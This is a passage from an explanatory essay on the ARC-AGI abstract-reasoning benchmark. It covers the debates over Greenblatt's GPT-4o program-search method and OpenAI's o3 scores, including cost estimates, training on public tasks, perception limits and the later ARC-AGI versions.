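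Chollet's supporters instead replied that Greenblatt had built just what Chollet recommended. On the podcast, Chollet had said that the way forward was a program search guided by a deep learning model's intuition, and that adding a code interpreter was "legitimate". A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted him as calling the combination "neurosymbolic", meaning that it joins a neural network to a system that follows explicit rules, here the Python interpreter.

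Greenblatt replied that if any use of Python makes a system neurosymbolic, it isn't very interesting to say that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. Human programmers also do much worse without an interpreter, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. The commenter answered that the claim was still meaningful, because a language model that scored highly by writing out the grids directly would refute it. The ARChitects came fairly close to this later that year, scoring 53.5% on the private set without Python programs, although they retrained their model on the hidden tasks.

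Chollet's general recipe describes Greenblatt's system well, and he gave it before he could have seen the result. He was less accurate when he asked why language models couldn't write the short programs that solve these puzzles, because GPT-4o wrote them for about half of Greenblatt's sample, though usually among thousands of failures.

Another commenter objected that Greenblatt had done the important thinking himself by studying the puzzles and devising a strategy, and that GPT-4o only carried out part of it. Greenblatt answered that we don't usually talk about people this way. We still say that an engineer did the engineering, even though the engineer depends on schools and design software. He added that most of his own effort went into writing examples and making up for GPT-4o's poor vision.

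Greenblatt's measurements partly support both sides. The better prompts added only five points at 1,024 programs, so the method didn't depend on the elaborate text layouts. But even the first prompt contained hand-written examples of reasoning, and he never measured how GPT-4o would do without them. He also came up with the revision step.

### Mitchell's assessment

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, found the method interesting but thought it violated the spirit of the benchmark. It needed a great deal of computation and human prompt-writing, and she doubted that it did any abstraction. She compared it to chess programs, which examine a huge number of moves, whereas a good human player understands the kind of position and considers only a few. In her view, being better at abstraction reduces the need to search.

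ARC Prize also objected that people consider only a handful of possible solutions, and that scores rise with the logarithm of computation in any brute-force search. That is true, but ARC Prize didn't account for how much search each system needs to reach a given score. Wind's program kept up to 10 million results for a task and scored 17% on the semi-private set, while Greenblatt's scored 43% with 2,048 programs. By Mitchell's standard, GPT-4o brought a good deal of something like abstraction to the search, though each of its programs took far more computing power to produce. Later models need even less search. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet solved about 21% of the paper's test tasks with a single program each.

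It is harder to say whether the abstraction is humanlike, which is what interests Mitchell. LeGris and colleagues compared Greenblatt's system with their online workers and found 225 public evaluation tasks that only people solved and two that only the system solved. The human count includes every task that at least one of about ten people solved, so it is fairer to compare the system's 42% with the average worker's 60%, both with two attempts. We can't tell from either figure how the system got its answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises AI studies for treating accuracy as a good proxy for the underlying ability. Greenblatt's method does produce readable programs, so someone could check whether the successful ones use the intended concepts.

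### What Greenblatt predicted

In his post, Greenblatt also gave a 70% chance that three top engineers with $10 million of computing power and a year to fine-tune GPT-4o could beat typical online workers on the public evaluation set, for less than $100 per task. He guessed that these workers would score about 70%, which turned out to be too high. He gave a 35% chance that the same team could reach 85%.

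Nobody ran that experiment, but six months later OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Greenblatt, who assumed at the time that the lower score cost about $20 per task, concluded that his forecasts had been reasonable but "maybe a bit underconfident in AI progress". Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* gives the cost as $200, which would exceed Greenblatt's $100 limit. Under either estimate, the 85% forecast fails within that limit, because only the far more expensive version passed 85%. Chollet had told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

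Greenblatt also gave a 60% chance that his exact method would beat typical workers if it used a next-generation model with much better vision, and a 30% chance that it would reach 85%. Berman ran the closest test, and credits Greenblatt's post as his inspiration in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. He used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o and revised programs over several generations, scoring 58.5% on the public evaluation set, just below the average worker's 60%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was hardly a next-generation model, so this result is weak evidence about the forecast. Berman's 2025 system, which replaced Python programs with instructions in English, scored 79.6% at $8.42 per task.

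Greenblatt's safest forecast was an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially raise scores. He considers it clearly correct if o3 counts as next-generation.

Greenblatt still did not think highly of the benchmark as a measure of what he calls transformative AI, meaning AI that could massively speed up research and development. A few days of work on prompts had raised the score enormously, and he saw no reason to expect the same gain on more realistic tasks. He also thought better vision would help far more with coloured grids than with most research. He preferred tests of whether AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, such as those from METR, an evaluation organisation with which he disclosed several conflicts of interest.

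He also thought the contest's limits on computing power made it less useful as a warning. A system that can do a job today at ten times the cost of human labour will probably do it for much less in a few years, and excluding expensive systems from the contest hides that early sign.

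## OpenAI's o3 score of December 2024 and the dispute over it

Six months after Greenblatt's post, an expensive system of the kind he had in mind took the benchmark's top score. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that o3-preview, an unreleased model, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same tasks, and OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 18% when ARC Prize tested it in September.

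Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps, or "chain of thought", before they answer. ARC Prize gave o3-preview the grids as rows of digits and asked it to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. The smaller run sampled six responses for each task, and the larger run sampled 1,024. As Mitchell understands it in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the system then returned the most common answer.

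The scores and token counts below come from ARC Prize. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The last column gives their cost at a flat rate of $80 per million.

| Set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $27 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $22 |
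| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,900 |

On the public evaluation set, even the smaller run did far better than the average online worker, who solved about 60% of the tasks with two attempts and 64% with three. But the rise was less sudden than the jump from 18% suggests. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list of scores by Knoop in which the full o1 scored 32% on its high setting and the more expensive o1 pro scored about 50%.

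Neither run could win the contest's grand prize, because o3-preview couldn't work offline. The smaller run took first place on the leaderboard for systems that use the internet, where entrants could spend up to $10,000.

### What the runs cost

Nobody could buy o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by counting tokens and applying another model's price. In December 2024 it used the price of o1, about $60 per million tokens, which made the smaller run $20 per task. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) puts the larger run at $3,460 per task at the same price. ARC Prize switched in March 2025 to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher, and in December 2025 to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. At that price, 57 million tokens cost $4,560.

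This explains why Greenblatt and Berman gave costs of $20 and $200 for the same run. It also left an error in ARC Prize's table, which still lists $167 per task for the smaller run on the public set. That figure implies about $600 per million tokens, while the other rows use $80. Anyone comparing the rows would wrongly conclude that the published tasks cost six times as much as the unpublished ones.

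ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, so o3-preview cost more than human labour at any of these prices. Mitchell objected that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She later withdrew the phrase, because training guides which lines of reasoning a model generates and the model doesn't try everything, but she still thought a good solver shouldn't need so much computation.

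Chollet replied that GPT-4 could not have reached such scores with any amount of computation. Greenblatt's results support him. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark with GPT-4o would have taken over 100 million programs per task, whereas o3-preview passed 85% with 1,024 samples. Each sample contained a great deal of reasoning, so the comparison overstates o3-preview's advantage somewhat, but hardly by a factor of 100,000. Chollet's formula for intelligence also penalizes a system for built-in knowledge and experience, but not for computation. The cost is a good reason to doubt that o3-preview was practical in 2024, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could handle unfamiliar puzzles.

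### Training on the public tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, said this raised "serious questions" about the announcement. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, argues that the benchmark is supposed to test whether a system can learn a new kind of task from scratch, and that o3 had already practised on ARC tasks.

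But Chollet published the training set so that test-takers could practise. It introduces the format and the Core Knowledge needed for the other tasks, and contest entrants had always used it. The ARChitects had also trained on hundreds of thousands of variations and synthetic puzzles. Rythm Garg of OpenAI said that ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and that the team did no extra fine-tuning for the benchmark and wasn't thinking about ARC when training the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these statements in *o3 oh my*, thought the small number of tasks was to o3's credit.

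There is some doubt about which tasks OpenAI used. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes them as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", not of the training set. If that means all 800 published tasks, at least 200 came from the public evaluation set, and the scores of 82.8% and 91.5% would be worth little. The phrase may just be loose wording. Either way, the semi-private tasks were unpublished, and o3-preview scored only four to seven points lower on them.

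The practice could still have helped o3-preview with the format and the common types of rule. ARC Prize had not tested a version without it, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the score came from it.

### How o3 works

OpenAI disclosed little about o3's design. Chollet guessed that it searches through possible chains of thought for each task, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game, with a second model judging which chains look promising. On this view, each chain of thought is a program written in English, and o3 does the kind of program search he had been recommending. He saw two weaknesses. A computer can't run an English program to check it against the demonstrations, so the judging model could be wrong about unfamiliar problems. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought from human experts.

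Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave a simpler account. He described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and said that o3 came from more of this training.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, used the token counts to argue in Interconnects that o3 did not need search. The total of 57 million tokens per task suggests an enormous search because no model could write a single response that long, but the total was divided among 1,024 samples. Each sample was about 56,000 tokens, which one model can write from beginning to end. Lambert added that a vote among the samples would account for the rest of the process.

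The smaller run also used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation apparently went into more samples rather than longer ones. On the public set, samples in the larger run were only half as long as in the smaller one, which fits this explanation less well. These figures can't rule out a hidden search, but McAleese's account requires fewer assumptions and comes from someone at OpenAI.

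The question matters because one of Chollet's defenders, in the argument over Greenblatt's system, had said that a language model scoring highly by writing out the grids directly would show that neurosymbolic methods are unnecessary. If McAleese is right, o3-preview did this, with a vote among its samples but apparently without running any code. Chollet can answer that the chain of thought is itself a program. But if any written reasoning counts as a program, it is hard to say what result would show that program search is unnecessary.

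### The puzzles it failed

Even the larger run failed 34 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, including some that people find very easy. In one of the failed tasks that ARC Prize published, the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and color blue every rectangle that the line crosses. Chollet took such failures as a sign that o3 differs fundamentally from human intelligence.

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), Mikel Bober-Irizar, co-author of the DreamCoder study, sorted the tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 could handle tasks of up to perhaps 4,096. The success rates of the online workers in the H-ARC study barely changed with size. The model o3 did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest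 ones.

A language model reads a grid row by row, so cells in the same column may be 60 tokens apart. A full-sized answer takes up to 1,800 tokens. Several of o3's failed answers clearly followed the right rule but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size.

Larger puzzles might also need harder reasoning, so Bober-Irizar took 39 tasks that the smaller model o1-mini had solved on its first try and doubled every row and column. The rule stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only eight of the enlarged versions. He had no access to o3, so he couldn't repeat the test on it.

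Most of the benchmark's tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size will gain many points at once, even if its reasoning has improved only a little. This suggests that the benchmark understated the reasoning of earlier models and exaggerated o3's advance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that perception is a bottleneck in puzzles of this type. Bober-Irizar still finds some fault with the models, since one could reasonably expect a general intelligence to cope with a bigger grid.

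### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. It scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort it returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format that had come out in March. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score under 30% on the new set even with a lot of computation.

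At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks and timed out or failed to respond on the rest. It got 82% of those 37 right, or about 30 tasks, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize had good reason to think the unanswered tasks were harder than average, because the earliest answers were the most accurate and models at lower effort had tended to fail the tasks that o3 left unanswered at high effort. ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard.

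The gap between 53% and 75.7% has several possible causes. OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model, that it had less computation for each answer, and that it had not been trained directly on ARC tasks. OpenAI had also trained it to process images and tuned it for chat and other products.

Less computation and the lack of direct practice seem the most likely explanations for the released model's lower score, but the two tests differed in too many ways to separate their effects. Between the two December runs, each doubling of the samples added about 1.6 points. If that trend held for smaller numbers, cutting six samples to one would lower the score by only about four points. The drop could be larger, because the first few samples may matter more than later ones and the released model may have reasoned for less time on each. The released model still scored 53%, well above the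 roughly 30% at which ARC Prize had seen other models with a single chain of thought level off. Direct practice on ARC tasks therefore can't explain all of o3's advantage over earlier models.

### A breakthrough, but not AGI

Chollet called the December result a "genuine breakthrough". He thought that o3, unlike older language models, could combine stored pieces into a new program for each task. This was a considerable change from September, when ARC Prize had described o1 as a shift from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, and had expected such models to struggle with problems that needed new reasoning. If o3 is mainly o1 with more training, as OpenAI's staff said, one of these descriptions must be at least partly wrong.

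Chollet nevertheless denied that o3 was AGI, because it failed some easy puzzles and would probably do badly on ARC-AGI-2. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Companies cannot train for this test as they can for a fixed set of puzzles. But people's failure to create such tasks would not prove that it is impossible.

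Pfister and Jud of Lab42, which organised the 2022 and 2023 contests, go further and argue that o3's score wasn't due to intelligence. They define intelligence by how efficiently an agent can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge, and they argue that the puzzles are much too easy a test of this for two reasons. The first is that every rule combines a small number of known operations, so the solver never has to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the hardest part. The second is that the solver can check any number of possible rules against the demonstrations before answering. That often isn't possible in the real world, where pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink and a driver can't try out a thousand ways of turning a corner.

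They would instead place an AI system in a series of simulated worlds it has never seen. In one it might have to build housing on Mars with a robot body, and in another produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. It would enter each world only once, so it couldn't rely on what it had learned there before.

Their criticism of the benchmark is strong, and the 2020 contest supports it, since Wind's program worked by trying huge numbers of combinations. Their claim that o3 tries predefined operations on a massive scale is much weaker, because their evidence is Chollet's guess about how o3 works. Nobody is known to have given o3 a list of operations like Wind's 142, and it scored 75.7% with just six samples. o3 may still try many rules within each chain of thought before settling on one, but people do that too when they work on a hard puzzle.

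### Did o3 find the intended rules?

Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested the reasoning behind correct answers more directly. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, they gave the released o3 and two other models the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". The models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, and the researchers judged whether the stated rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

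With text input, medium effort and access to Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles on one attempt, while people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

In one puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Here o3 found the intended rule, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest values, sorted them by number and took the second smallest. This matched the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer, but a person looking at the picture would never see the numbers, which are only arbitrary codes for colours.

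The difference between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, which were missing or unclear. If all of those were unintended too, the human figure would be 26%. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether people would use similar shortcuts if given numbers.

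When o3 received images instead, its score fell to 29.2%, but it gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often found the rule but couldn't produce the correct answer, which fits Bober-Irizar's finding about perception. The results suggest that o3 usually finds the intended rule, and that its score can overstate or understate this ability.

### Later models and later versions

By July 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-1 were so close to the maximum that it could measure little further progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the benchmark's semi-private set and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 had scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 about 15 months earlier.

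There is a new reason to doubt these scores. *ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours in its reasoning although the organisers had given it only numbers. It called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark's colour codes do. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have recognised the format from its training data.

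The organisers believe that models now "overfit" to both versions of the benchmark, even without having seen the hidden tasks. If the public and hidden tasks are similar enough, a reasoning model trained on many public ones can also solve the hidden ones. *ARC Prize 2025* leaves open whether companies did this on purpose and does not estimate how many points it adds to a score. Some training was certainly deliberate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 says the company trained the model on tasks from both public sets, but not on the semi-private set.

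A score of 97.5% in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar problems than it would have been in 2019. Better evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026 with a different format. The player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. The test measures whether the player succeeds and how many actions they need.

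*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model ARC Prize tested at the benchmark's launch scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and that Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions and 99.9% under another set-up.

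The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should succeed under the standard conditions, which also allow a fair comparison between companies. For comparison with people, the 99.9% is arguably more relevant, because human players don't forget their reasoning between moves.

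With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Overfitting may have contributed here too, since developers could have used ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games for practice, but it is a less convincing explanation because the format was only about five months old.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. The test Chollet proposed in 2024 considers only tasks that ordinary people find easy, so it would not count against AI if it did badly at both of these.
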